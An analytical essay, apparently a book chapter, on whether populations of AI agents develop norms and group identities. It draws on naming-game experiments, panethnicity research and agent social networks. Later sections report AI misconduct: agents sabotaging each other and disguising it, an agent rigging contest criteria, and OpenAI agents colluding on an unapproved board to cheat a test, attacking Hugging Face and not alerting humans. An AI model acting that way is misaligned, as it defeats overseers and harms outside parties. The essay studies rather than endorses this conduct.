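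*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests that do not depend on what goes on inside an agent:

1. Do the members of a population come to behave alike?
2. Do they keep one another in line? Each must be able to affect something that the others act as if they care about, and the pattern should normally disappear if the experimenter takes that power away.
3. Can other populations settle on a different pattern under similar conditions?

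The third test rules out cases where competition pushes everyone toward the same behavior. For example, high-speed trading firms all try to be as fast as possible because a slower firm would lose to the others.

The paper concludes that the naming game passes all three tests, but it passes the third only weakly because some letters win so often. It may fail the third test in a very large population, where every run can end with the same word. Whether a shared word counts as a norm would then depend on the number of agents. This seems odd, but it follows from the idea that a norm must be partly arbitrary.

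The naming game also passes the second test only on a generous reading. After a mismatch, the rules of the game deduct points equally from the agent that kept to the convention and the one that broke it. A commuter who tuts at someone on the wrong side of an escalator, by contrast, chooses to do so, and the tut is unpleasant only for the offender.

Even a clear pass would show only that agents can sustain a norm when an experimenter gives them a reason to, not which norms they would form for reasons of their own. The paper's example is an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It is told to get a good deal, but its training also inclines it to be helpful, including to the supplier's agent. Nobody has scored either aim, so no table of payoffs will predict which norms would develop among thousands of such agents.

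Some evidence suggests that models bring concerns of this kind with them. The paper cites an experiment in which models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models gave in to their peers more often when there was a social reason to, such as a named ballot instead of a secret one, or colleagues they would have to keep working with, even though no points depended on the vote. But the peers were only text in a prompt, so the experiment shows a readiness to respond to social pressure, not that a group maintained a norm.

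The paper suggests running the same situation with and without an explicit payoff. It also recommends measuring what agents do rather than what they say, since an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again. Comparing the two runs would help the operator of two teams in conflict. If a team keeps its norm only because its prompt rewards doing so, the operator can end the clash by editing the prompt. If the norm survives without the reward, the operator will have to look for its source in the team's notes or in the model's training.

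### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic has tested what agents do when their goals cannot all be met. It told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models, for four hours per run.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the run never settled.

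Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were in the second group. Runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic's text does not give exact shares for the other endings.

In a typical truce, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. The 98 percent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent had already won by force and then reversed it. A truce could also fail the people who gave the instructions. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers dropped their assignments. One contestant looked for criteria that would seem neutral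 but favour its own language.

The assigned goals caused this conflict, not group culture. The three agents had the same weights and no shared past, and each acted alone, so there were no group norms to clash. An investigator who found two real teams sabotaging each other should therefore compare their instructions before looking for cultural differences. The experiment does suggest one way such a conflict could later divide groups. Each agent at first mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. If whole teams made the same mistake and recorded the supposed hostility in their notes, newcomers would inherit a reason to distrust the other team even after someone had corrected the instructions.

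### Scarce resources

Agents with identical instructions still compete when a resource is scarce. In Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven small language models competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. The agents that tried won the round if there was room for all of them, and otherwise those that held back won.

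Each agent's model predicted demand from recent rounds, and a number called the agent's disposition determined how far the agent acted on that prediction or against it. In the most elaborate version, agents could also form what Johnson calls tribes. The agents usually split within about 50 rounds into two opposing tribes of three, with one agent left over. A model from the OPT family joined two Pythia models instead of the other OPT model, which Johnson describes as sorting by disposition rather than lineage.

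That conclusion needs caution because Johnson assigned the agents' starting dispositions and used software that made them favour tribes with similar dispositions. All three GPT-2 agents began as followers of their predictions and both Pythia agents as opponents, so only the OPT pair could have separated the effect of disposition from that of lineage. Johnson acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such agents would form groups without the added software.

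A division between groups can help or harm the whole population, depending on how much there is to share. In a version with 15 agents, tribes reduced the proportion of rounds with too many users by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six, but increased it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. The effect changed from helpful to harmful when there was room for about half the agents. When space is short, the worst danger is that everyone tries at once, and opposing tribes prevent this because one tends to hold back when the other tries. When there is plenty of space, agents that act independently rarely exceed it, but a tribe that moves together makes demand less steady.

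### Different models in one society

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Emergence AI, compared five simulated towns of ten agents each over 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models, which came from different companies. Agents needed energy to survive and could propose and vote on laws. Explicit rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software let agents break them.

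All ten agents survived in each of the Claude and Gemini towns, three survived in the mixed town, and none survived in the Grok or GPT-5-mini towns. The table shows the percentage of agents' actions that broke the rules.

| Model | Alone | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

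Akkil and colleagues call these changes normative drift and argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The figures for Grok fit this idea well. The figures for Claude hardly count as evidence, because one agent committed all three violations, and the two Claude agents took more than 8,000 actions between them. The cause is uncertain even for Grok. Its agents may have adopted their neighbours' standards, or they may have had fewer attacks to retaliate against.

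Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, while the third Gemini agent committed only three. Agents running the same model can therefore behave very differently within one society. Agents in the mixed town also cast more votes than those in any other town, but only about 55 percent of their votes were in favour, compared with 98 percent in the Claude town. This could reflect normative disagreement between models, but the voting record does not show whether agents disagreed about fairness or about the facts.

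The results come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The agents in the mixed town had no history when they arrived, so the town brought together different models rather than different cultures. To see what happens when two established groups meet, the researchers could let the Claude and Gemini towns develop separately for a week and then move half the agents from each town, with their memories, into the other.

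## How separate groups merge under a wider identity

If half the agents from a Claude town moved into a Gemini town, one group might give up its habits. Among people, this is called assimilation if the group also stops thinking of itself as separate. The two groups might instead blend their habits, which is closer to what happened when the Acadians and their neighbours became Cajuns. Or both might keep their habits but start to treat each other as members of a larger group. This is called panethnicity, and the Creek towns are an example.

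"Asian American" is a modern panethnic identity. In the late 1960s, Yuji Ichioka and Emma Gee wanted to unite the Asian activists they had seen at demonstrations. They went through the roster of a mostly white anti-war party and called everyone they could find with an Asian surname. The name they coined now covers more than 45 groups, according to Russell Sage Foundation's *Dina Okamoto on the Construction of Panethnicity*.

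### Why people adopt a wider identity

Outsiders often group people together before those people identify as a group. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote the sociologist Yen Le Espiritu, who argues that people in an imposed category may share nothing except the feature outsiders used to single them out. But if an attacker doesn't distinguish Korean Americans from Chinese Americans, each group has a reason to care what happens to the other. Espiritu concludes that such lumping "necessarily leads to protective panethnicity".

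"Necessarily" seems too strong, because being lumped together can give a group a reason to stress its difference. During the Second World War, some Chinese Americans wore badges saying they were Chinese so that nobody would mistake them for Japanese.

Shared interests can also bring groups together. Okamoto (2003), in *Toward a Theory of Panethnicity*, considered whether groups of different national origins might unite because they compete with other ethnic or racial groups, or because they are concentrated in the same kinds of work. Okamoto (2014), in *Redefining Race*, emphasises the second explanation. Segregation into similar occupations and industries gave Asians of different origins a shared experience of discrimination, and they developed shared interests from it.

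In 1990, Lopez and Espiritu compared four broad groupings in the United States (Asian Americans, Native Americans, Latinos and Indo Americans) to see whether similar social position or similar culture did more to unite the subgroups within each. Panethnicity had developed furthest among Asian Americans and Indo Americans, whose subgroups were the most alike in social position despite large cultural differences. Most Latino subgroups shared a language, but panethnicity had developed less among them. Four cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that groups can unite without first becoming culturally alike.

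Organisations then have to make the wider identity useful. G. Cristina Mora's *Making Hispanics* (2014) describes how activists, government officials and the media jointly shaped the category "Hispanic". Activists could use a larger group to gain political influence, officials to produce statistics, and the media to reach a national audience. Okamoto likewise treats "Asian American" as an identity that its members deliberately negotiated.

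The wider identity often remains secondary. *Panethnicity as a reactive identity* reports that one-fifth of respondents to the 2013 National Survey of Latinos identified most often as "Hispanic" or "Latino". The rest most often used a term for their family's origin, such as Mexican, or called themselves American. They may still have accepted the wider label, because the question was only about the identity they used most. The survey is more than a decade old, and the article notes that people have become more willing to identify in panethnic terms.

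A fully assimilated family would have no separate identity left to choose, whereas people in a panethnic group can still use both identities. An experimenter could look for this distinction among agents by sending one agent the same request from its own team, a partner team and a stranger. If the teams had fully merged, the agent would treat the first two senders alike. If they shared only a wider identity, it would favour the partner team over the stranger but still treat its own team differently in some matters.

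### Shared interests and shared protocols

Agents can be in similar positions. Two companies' agents might check the same kind of code, under the same spending limits, for the same customers. But their interests come largely from their instructions, so being in similar positions need not give them shared interests. When Anthropic's agents sold the same goods and had a private channel, they did find a shared interest and soon fixed prices, without needing a shared identity to do so.

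The closest counterpart to an organisation that serves several ethnic groups may be a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages between programs. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. A program called a server lists its tools and the input format each needs. The agent's software sends a request in that format, and the server returns the result.

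Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, in 2025. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, receive updates and collect the result. Neither agent has to reveal its memory, tools or reasoning.

Two teams can therefore work together without reading each other's notes. Suppose the merged shop's two teams exchange delivery dates through a tool that accepts only the year-month-day format. Their parcels will leave on time even if each team keeps its old format in its own notes. Because the difference no longer causes problems, the teams are under much less pressure to give it up.

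A protocol can deliver one team's demand for an equal share of the computing budget and the other team's refusal, but it cannot resolve their dispute. Teams that share a protocol can therefore cooperate without sharing norms or feeling any solidarity.

### When two languages meet

Groups without a protocol may develop a common language through contact. Graesser, Cho and Kiela studied this in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019), using small neural networks that started with no shared way of communicating. In each game, two agents saw different parts of a picture and the same ten captions. They exchanged messages of ones and zeros, then each chose a caption. They were rewarded if both chose correctly, which gradually gave the messages meaning.

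The researchers trained two communities separately, so that each developed its own language. They then connected about a fifth of the possible pairs between the communities and continued training. When a community of ten was connected to a clearly smaller one, the larger community's language became dominant. When the two were equal or nearly equal in size, a mixed language arose.

To trace a language's ancestry, the researchers had agents from after the contact play with saved copies of agents from before it. When one community had been larger, the later agents understood its old language almost perfectly and the smaller community's hardly better than chance. They partly understood both old languages when the communities had been equal in size. The mixed languages were also simpler, with fewer ways to express the same thing. Creoles, human languages that grow out of contact between other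 languages, are often simplified in a similar way.

Size probably mattered for the same reason as in the earlier example of 10 agents joining 90, where only the newcomers met mostly outsiders and so gained by switching. In these experiments, games between communities were as frequent overall as games within them. By a rough calculation, when ten agents met three, outsiders made up about 89 percent of the smaller community's contacts but only 35 percent of the larger one's. When ten met ten, outsiders made up 50 percent of each community's contacts, so neither had a stronger reason to switch. However, a committed minority can sometimes overturn a majority's established convention.

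Agents that never met an outsider also learned the common language, because they picked it up from members who had. But this required enough connections. When games between communities were twice as frequent as games within them, and 10 percent of the possible pairs were connected, games between the communities succeeded 42 percent of the time after 200,000 plays. Connecting 20 percent raised the success rate to 66 percent, and further connections made almost no difference.

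Contact did not always produce a single language. When Graesser and colleagues linked five communities in a chain, neighbours understood each other almost as well as they understood their own members, but the communities at the two ends could not understand each other. Doubling the size of the middle community brought it and its neighbours closer together but reduced understanding between the most distant communities. When all five had direct contact, they all understood one another.

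### Contact between language models

The agents in those experiments learned by changing their weights, whereas contact normally affects language-model agents only through their contexts. Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested the effect of context alone in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, where ten agents chose among ten invented labels over 200 rounds. They used small models, including TinyLlama, Yi and several sizes of Qwen.

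Contact helped agents reach agreement only if they kept some record of it. None of 45 groups running on a single model ended in agreement when agents had no record of their partners' choices, but every group agreed at least briefly when agents could see their last three or ten encounters.

Agreement also depended on which agents met. In a population of four different models, no run reached full agreement when the software paired agents with the most similar preferences, even though every agent took part in every round. When the software instead connected agents from different clusters of preferences, and agents had a memory, 14 of 18 runs ended in agreement. An operator who assigns agents with similar habits to work together may therefore unintentionally maintain a division.

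Some combinations of models did not merge even with frequent contact. One population of Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama agents repeatedly split eight to two along family lines. Over three runs, the Yi agents had about a thousand chances to switch to a label used by one of the others, and the others had about as many chances to switch to a Yi agent's label. Yi agents switched at most 3 percent of the time and the others at most 5.7 percent. Groups made up only of Yi agents agreed in all 18 comparable runs, so being able to coordinate with their own kind evidently does not guarantee that agents can merge with another group.

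This result may not apply to current models, which are much better at working with unfamiliar partners. Claude, Kimi and Gemini agents had no trouble sharing invented names in Jones and Hauert's text store. The groups in Saab and Abdallah's experiment also formed during the run, so neither had a long-established convention.

Contact may change attitudes less than it changes labels. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) simulated users from India, Japan and the United States discussing how international trade affects wages. The simulated Americans hardly changed their position, which the study attributes to the use of different languages. But agents that portray people from particular countries have a reason to stay in character, so the design may have preserved some of the difference.

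People can pull models towards human habits. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared vocabularies invented between people, between models, and between people and models. The mixed pairs' vocabularies were more like the human ones than the models' own. In larger groups, the balance between people and agents probably matters. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that raising the share of agents did not change a group steadily in one direction.

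### A taste for text written by AI

The widest identity agents could share is "AI". Outsiders already use this category, for instance when a website blocks all automated visitors, whichever company's model they run on. By Espiritu's reasoning, such treatment could encourage solidarity if agents noticed it and could overcome it by helping one another. It could also weaken solidarity if a well-behaved agent tried to prove that it was not like the others.

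*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) could be read as evidence that models already favour their own kind. The researchers gave five models pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a model, describing 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The prompt asked which item to recommend, without identifying the author of either text. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first.

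They also asked 13 people the question, six for each kind of item. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written text.

| Item | Model that wrote the text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
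| Film | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was largest for products and absent for films that GPT-3.5 had described. If the model-written texts were simply better, people should have preferred them about as often as models did. However, so few people took part that the exact size of the gap is uncertain, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether models were choosing their own writing rather than AI writing in general. After adjusting for how appealing each writer was and how strongly each chooser favoured model-written text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true difference of 5 points. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, as he runs a company that measures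 how AI systems describe brands, but the analysis uses the original study's public data. Żatuchin also reviews several studies of models as graders that did find a preference of 3 to 12 points for text from the same model family.

The pattern in Laurito and colleagues' data looks a little like panethnicity, because the broad category affected the models' choices and the narrow one did not. But the models may simply prefer smooth, predictable prose, which would not amount to a shared identity. A person who used GPT-4 to write an advertisement would have benefited just as much as an AI seller. The experiment did not test whether the models recognised the author as an AI, or whether they would have treated that author differently in any other way.

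Experiments that change only the label are a better test of identity. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models trusted peers labelled as AI slightly more than unlabelled peers, but did not clearly discount those labelled as human the way they discounted other outsiders. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people, or that the models may have assumed the unlabelled peers were human.

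Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, found still less sign of a common AI identity. They divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them distribute points, where giving more to one recipient meant giving less to another. Agents favoured their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. The researchers attribute the change to a norm, learned in training, about how to treat people.

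### Pooled notes and contradictory norms

Merging groups is much easier in practice with agents than with people. Ichioka and Gee had to telephone activists one by one, and each could say no. An operator can give thousands of agents a common name in a single instruction and put all their notes in one folder. This works even when averaging the weights of the agents' models would not produce a useful model.

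But the name alone would not create a wider identity, just as the traders' word "Creek" did not create one by itself. The identity would outlast the operator's instruction only if it became part of the agents' notes and their dealings with one another.

Pooling notes also combines contradictory rules without resolving them. In the earlier example of two teams with ten conventions, each convention had an 18 percent chance of differing, so the combined notes would contain about two contradictions on average. An operator could settle a clash over date formats by picking either one, but a clash over the budget is harder to settle. If one team's rule is to spend money where it earns most and the other's is to divide it equally, every agent in the merged team will have both rules in its context, and the teams' disagreement becomes a contradiction that each agent faces whenever it spends money.

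The order of the notes may then decide which rule an agent follows. Saab and Abdallah showed models short histories in which two records supported one label and a third supported another. When the conflicting record came last, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 favoured that record's label in 92 percent of tests, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so in 25 percent. When four records supported the other label, the smaller model still favoured the last record's label in 69 percent of tests, and the larger model did so in 3 percent.

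These were records of other agents' choices, and models may treat written rules differently. In whole populations, a conflicting record disrupted agreement only temporarily, but a rule at the end of a shared file would stay there until somebody moved it. If agents in the merged team ran on different models, some might follow the latest rule and others the one with more support. Pooling the notes would then have divided the agents by model instead of by their original team.

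Panethnic groups can often avoid such problems because their members need to agree only on what they do together. Korean and Vietnamese Americans can campaign against the same discriminatory law without agreeing on how to celebrate the new year. Similarly, the operator could write common rules only for shared work and let each team keep its own rules for its own work.

This solution does not cover the budget, because the teams share it. Giving each team half the money to spend by its own rule would not be neutral, since one team wanted an equal division between teams and the other opposed it. Somebody with authority over both teams would still have to choose.

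## Groups of agents observed outside controlled experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the members, labels and payoffs, and used software to control which agents met. Agents have also gathered in larger numbers with less supervision, on social networks built for them and, in 2026, on message boards that OpenAI's agents set up without permission. These cases show what agents do when nobody has arranged the situation to produce a convention, but they have no control groups, so it is harder to tell what caused the agents' behaviour.

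### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network, similar to X, in which every account belongs to an agent. A person writes a short description of a character, called a backstory, and the agent decides for itself what to post and whom to follow. It keeps a memory of its past actions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 32,000 agents and 7 million English posts from April 2023 to May 2024.

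They first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. They converted each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then averaged these for each agent. The similarity of two agents is

Sim = (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two agents' averages, and a higher value means the agents write about more similar things. Hashemi and Macy divided the network into communities based on who followed whom. On average, an agent was 1.22 times as similar to members of its own community as to randomly chosen outsiders.

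Much of this similarity existed before the agents connected. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to connect with a similar agent as with a random one. After they connected, their similarity rose sixfold over a year. Meanwhile, agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less. The sixfold rise also appeared among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so human-written backstories cannot explain it.

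Hashemi and Macy regard this as evidence consistent with social influence, but other explanations are possible. Agents could unfollow one another, so the connections that lasted a year may have been between agents that already had more in common. A change in the underlying models could also have made all agents more alike, connected or not. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Chirper.ai ran its agents on a pool of model variants, so some agents may have followed others that sounded like them because they shared a variant. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same year would help separate influence from general drift.

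The agents developed subjects of their own. The topics least related to their backstories included #AIRights and the theory that the world is a simulation. Agents also discussed Yellowstone Park in a sense that people would not recognise. They disagreed about humans, using hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Such a hashtag could become a group marker if agents used it to choose whom to follow or help.

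### Moltbook

Moltbook, another social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon had more than two million registered accounts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether taking part changed how agents behaved and found almost no sign that it did.

The average subject of the posts settled within days, but individual posts remained as varied as before, and agents kept dropping old phrases and introducing new ones. Agents with at least ten posts changed little between the first half of their posts and the second. These changes had no common direction and did not bring agents closer to the average.

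To find out whether agents learned from votes, Li and colleagues took each agent's posts in batches of, for example, ten and calculated

NP = Δ_bottom − Δ_top

Here Δ_top is the change, from one batch to the next, in the distance between the agent's average post and its most popular posts in the first batch. Δ_bottom is the same change for its least popular posts. NP is positive if the agent's posts moved towards its most popular ones and away from its least popular ones. NP averaged close to zero, and shuffling the votes at random made almost no difference. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on an agent's later posts.

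No agent stayed influential for long. The researchers also published 45 posts asking which users were most influential or which posts were most notable. Only 15 received any comments. Only one received comments that named real users or posts, and those comments were inconsistent with one another.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. Moltbook's agents can have their own memories, but they have no common record from which a newcomer could learn how things are done. Earlier experiments suggest other reasons. Unlike an agent in the naming game, a Moltbook agent gained nothing by matching its neighbours, and it may never have seen how many votes its posts received. Some populations of Llama agents also failed to agree when the software kept reshuffling their partners, and a site with thousands of active accounts probably has a similar effect.

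The site's size also overstates how much its agents interacted. By 8 February, only 38,830 accounts had written a post and 18,285 had written a comment. Three accounts had written about a quarter of all 1.8 million comments. The busiest had averaged roughly one comment every six seconds since the site opened, which looks more like broadcasting than conversation.

Agents coordinated quickly when they had something to gain. Li and colleagues found that thousands of posts led to schemes for minting tokens such as memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes).

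The results from Moltbook and Chirper.ai conflict less than they appear to. If connected agents on Chirper.ai became six times as similar in a year at a steady rate, they would have become only about 6 percent more similar in twelve days, the period the Moltbook data cover. The Moltbook study also mainly measured what agents wrote about, and two of the site's forums could have adopted different rules for replying to posts without changing their subjects.

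AI Village, a project of the nonprofit organisation Sage, has fewer agents but has run since April 2025. Its agents use models from several companies, share a group chat, and keep notes from one session to the next. New models join from time to time, so a custom that outlasted the original agents would meet the condition of persistence. It would still be hard to tell whether a shared behaviour was a custom of the village, a tendency of the models, or a result of the goals the operators set.

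### A group that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and intended each to work alone. Many received impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents found one another on an unapproved message board and began working together to cheat on the test. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

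Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the social life of this group from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. They warn that the model often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

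Agents named themselves, often after their tasks. The agent that started the board named itself PHASEONE10841, after a program it had to attack. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself under a similar name. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of agents. Other agents with identical tasks called one another "exact duplicates" and formed teams. A shared task was therefore the closest thing to kinship on the board. Agents called the whole group the "collective".

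They also developed rules for managing shared work. An "owner" was responsible for a piece of the work, "HOLD" meant that others should leave something alone, and "VETO" blocked a proposal. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding. A teammate hesitated to replace the file, looked up what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent asked the board for permission to email a real person and obeyed when the request was vetoed.

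The rules did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. Agents sometimes ignored a HOLD, and at least one agent that had issued one was alarmed when someone appeared to break it. Agents whose experiments set off false alarms apologised to the board. These reactions suggest that the rules were norms as well as conventions, because agents had to account for breaking them.

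The spread of personal mailboxes shows how hard it is to tell copying from reinvention. On 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and adopted the format within minutes. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages using mailboxes. Copies of one model can evidently invent the same custom separately, as isolated groups did in the naming game, and also learn it from one another.

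### Pressure from peers

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but might help the others. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had nearly used up their budgets. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay, and a recruiter told it to "please honor commit". The agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go", and apparently went ahead.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they expected the scorer to disqualify them for having already obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it, but PHASEONE10841 passed this false belief on to its successor. Agents that still hoped to pass could be cautious. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its score seemed too great.

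On 11 July, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* presents this as the prevailing logic, although it comes from a single agent. Another agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. The high participation rate fits Chen's finding that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, but it doesn't prove that conformity was the cause, because the newcomers also faced the same problem.

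### What later agents took up

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on a newer model then joined the group, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reconstructed the wider events from OpenAI's report and the outside investigation.

Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because of some outside process. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some of the remaining agents began to sign important messages so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 agents set up signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day. A later wave of agents found the board, took up the practice and sent many more signed messages.

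The custom of using signatures passed through text to agents that had never met most of the group. This is a natural version of the test in which an experimenter replaces a group's members. But signatures were also useful to the later agents, so they may have adopted them for that reason alone, without thinking of themselves as members of the same group.

An earlier group may have passed on its habits differently, through training. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on a board without permission since May, during training. OpenAI erased that board on 6 July, so the agents that created the July board could not have read the old messages. Patel points out, however, that training had rewarded the internal model for using such a board, because messages from other agents helped it succeed. If so, the habit would have survived in the model's weights after the messages were erased, and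 the July group would have inherited the earlier group's readiness to cooperate but not its customs.

### The board on the German wiki

In September 2026, Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on an almost abandoned German wiki by a separate group of agents, who identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to look up facts on the web in several rounds, sometimes with only about a minute to answer, and used the wiki to pool their answers. They first wrote there on 24 May, began messaging one another directly in mid-June, and had almost stopped posting by 22 June, more than two weeks before the July board began.

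The researchers think the agents on the July board were probably a distinct group, and their customs differed from those of the wiki agents. Wiki agents gave pages long descriptive titles, such as "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", which identifies a data source and the subject of a question. A typical message on the July board began with "zz", followed by a code for a question or an answer, the sender's name, and often a recipient and an address for replies.

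The difference in customs is weak evidence of two cultures, because the groups had different tasks and wrote in different places. A wiki needs page titles, and agents racing to answer a question need to find the right page quickly. The board that OpenAI erased in July, which was in use at the same time as the wiki, would be a better comparison, but much less is known about it.

Both groups set up regular signals whose absence would show that an agent had stopped running. One wiki agent also began a page title with "ZZZ", but did so because of the site's alphabetical order. An investigator could easily mistake that resemblance for evidence of contact between the groups.

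Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts carried 3,700 different self-given names, or about five posts per name. Unless agents changed their names often, membership must have turned over many times while the practice of sharing answers continued. The group may also have extended beyond the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports traces that agents left elsewhere.

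### How the cases fare on the four tests

The table shows whether each population meets the conditions of difference, persistence, recognition and treatment. AI Village is missing because no one has yet run a suitable test on it.

| Population | Difference | Persistence | Recognition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirper.ai communities | Slight | Unknown | No evidence | Agents preferred to follow similar agents |
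| Moltbook | None found | None found | No evidence | Unknown |
| July board at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for signed messages | Of individuals more than the group | Partly |
| German wiki | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

Chirper.ai agents treated accounts similar to their own differently from other accounts. They preferred certain content, much as a person might follow only accounts about cats, and there is no sign that they recognised the communities that Hashemi and Macy found.

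The July board is the strongest case. Its agents had customs that others taking the same test had no chance to learn. But its boundary was very open. An agent became a member just by finding the board, and the others accepted it at once. Names and signatures helped agents tell members apart, but did little to distinguish members from strangers.

Agents on the July board helped one another freely and sometimes asked the board what was allowed. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The lack of reports could reflect loyalty to the group, but some agents thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. The agents also had no rival group to treat worse than their own, so their behaviour is clearer evidence of cooperation than of favouritism.

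### Whether a common task explains the group

Most of the cooperation on the July board can be explained without group identity. Agents with impossible tasks all wanted a general way to cheat, and one agent's discovery could help them all. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers or the collective. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not check the classifications in detail.

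Some agents helped others to their own disadvantage, which self-interest doesn't explain. Training may explain much of this, since OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents. A model trained to help other agents might have made the same sacrifices for any agent that asked, whether or not it belonged to the board.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that a group identity may also have spread through the messages, because models can change what they identify with in response to a conversation. Hao and Ho's experiments make this plausible, since a small amount of training changed what their models regarded as themselves. But the paper bases this suggestion on one word in a few excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and an agent can write "we" or "swarm" because its peers do, without changing how it treats anyone.

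A people can also form around a common problem. The Catawba Nation began with alliances against slave raiders and outlasted the raids. The agents on the July board stopped running before their common problem went away, so we don't know whether they would have remained a group without it. An experimenter could give agents from such a board a new task on which they had no reason to cooperate, then see whether they still favoured one another over equally useful strangers. If they did, the common problem would no longer be enough to explain why they favoured one another.

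### The dispute over calling them civilizations

Patel wrote that three successive secret "civilizations" had arisen at OpenAI: the group that began during training in May, the one that attacked Hugging Face, and the one that found its board afterwards. Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that critics of the word accused Patel of needless anthropomorphism that distracted from OpenAI's responsibility. Patel replied that the agents had set up their own hierarchy and rules, and that anyone who saw an alien species do the same would call it a civilization.

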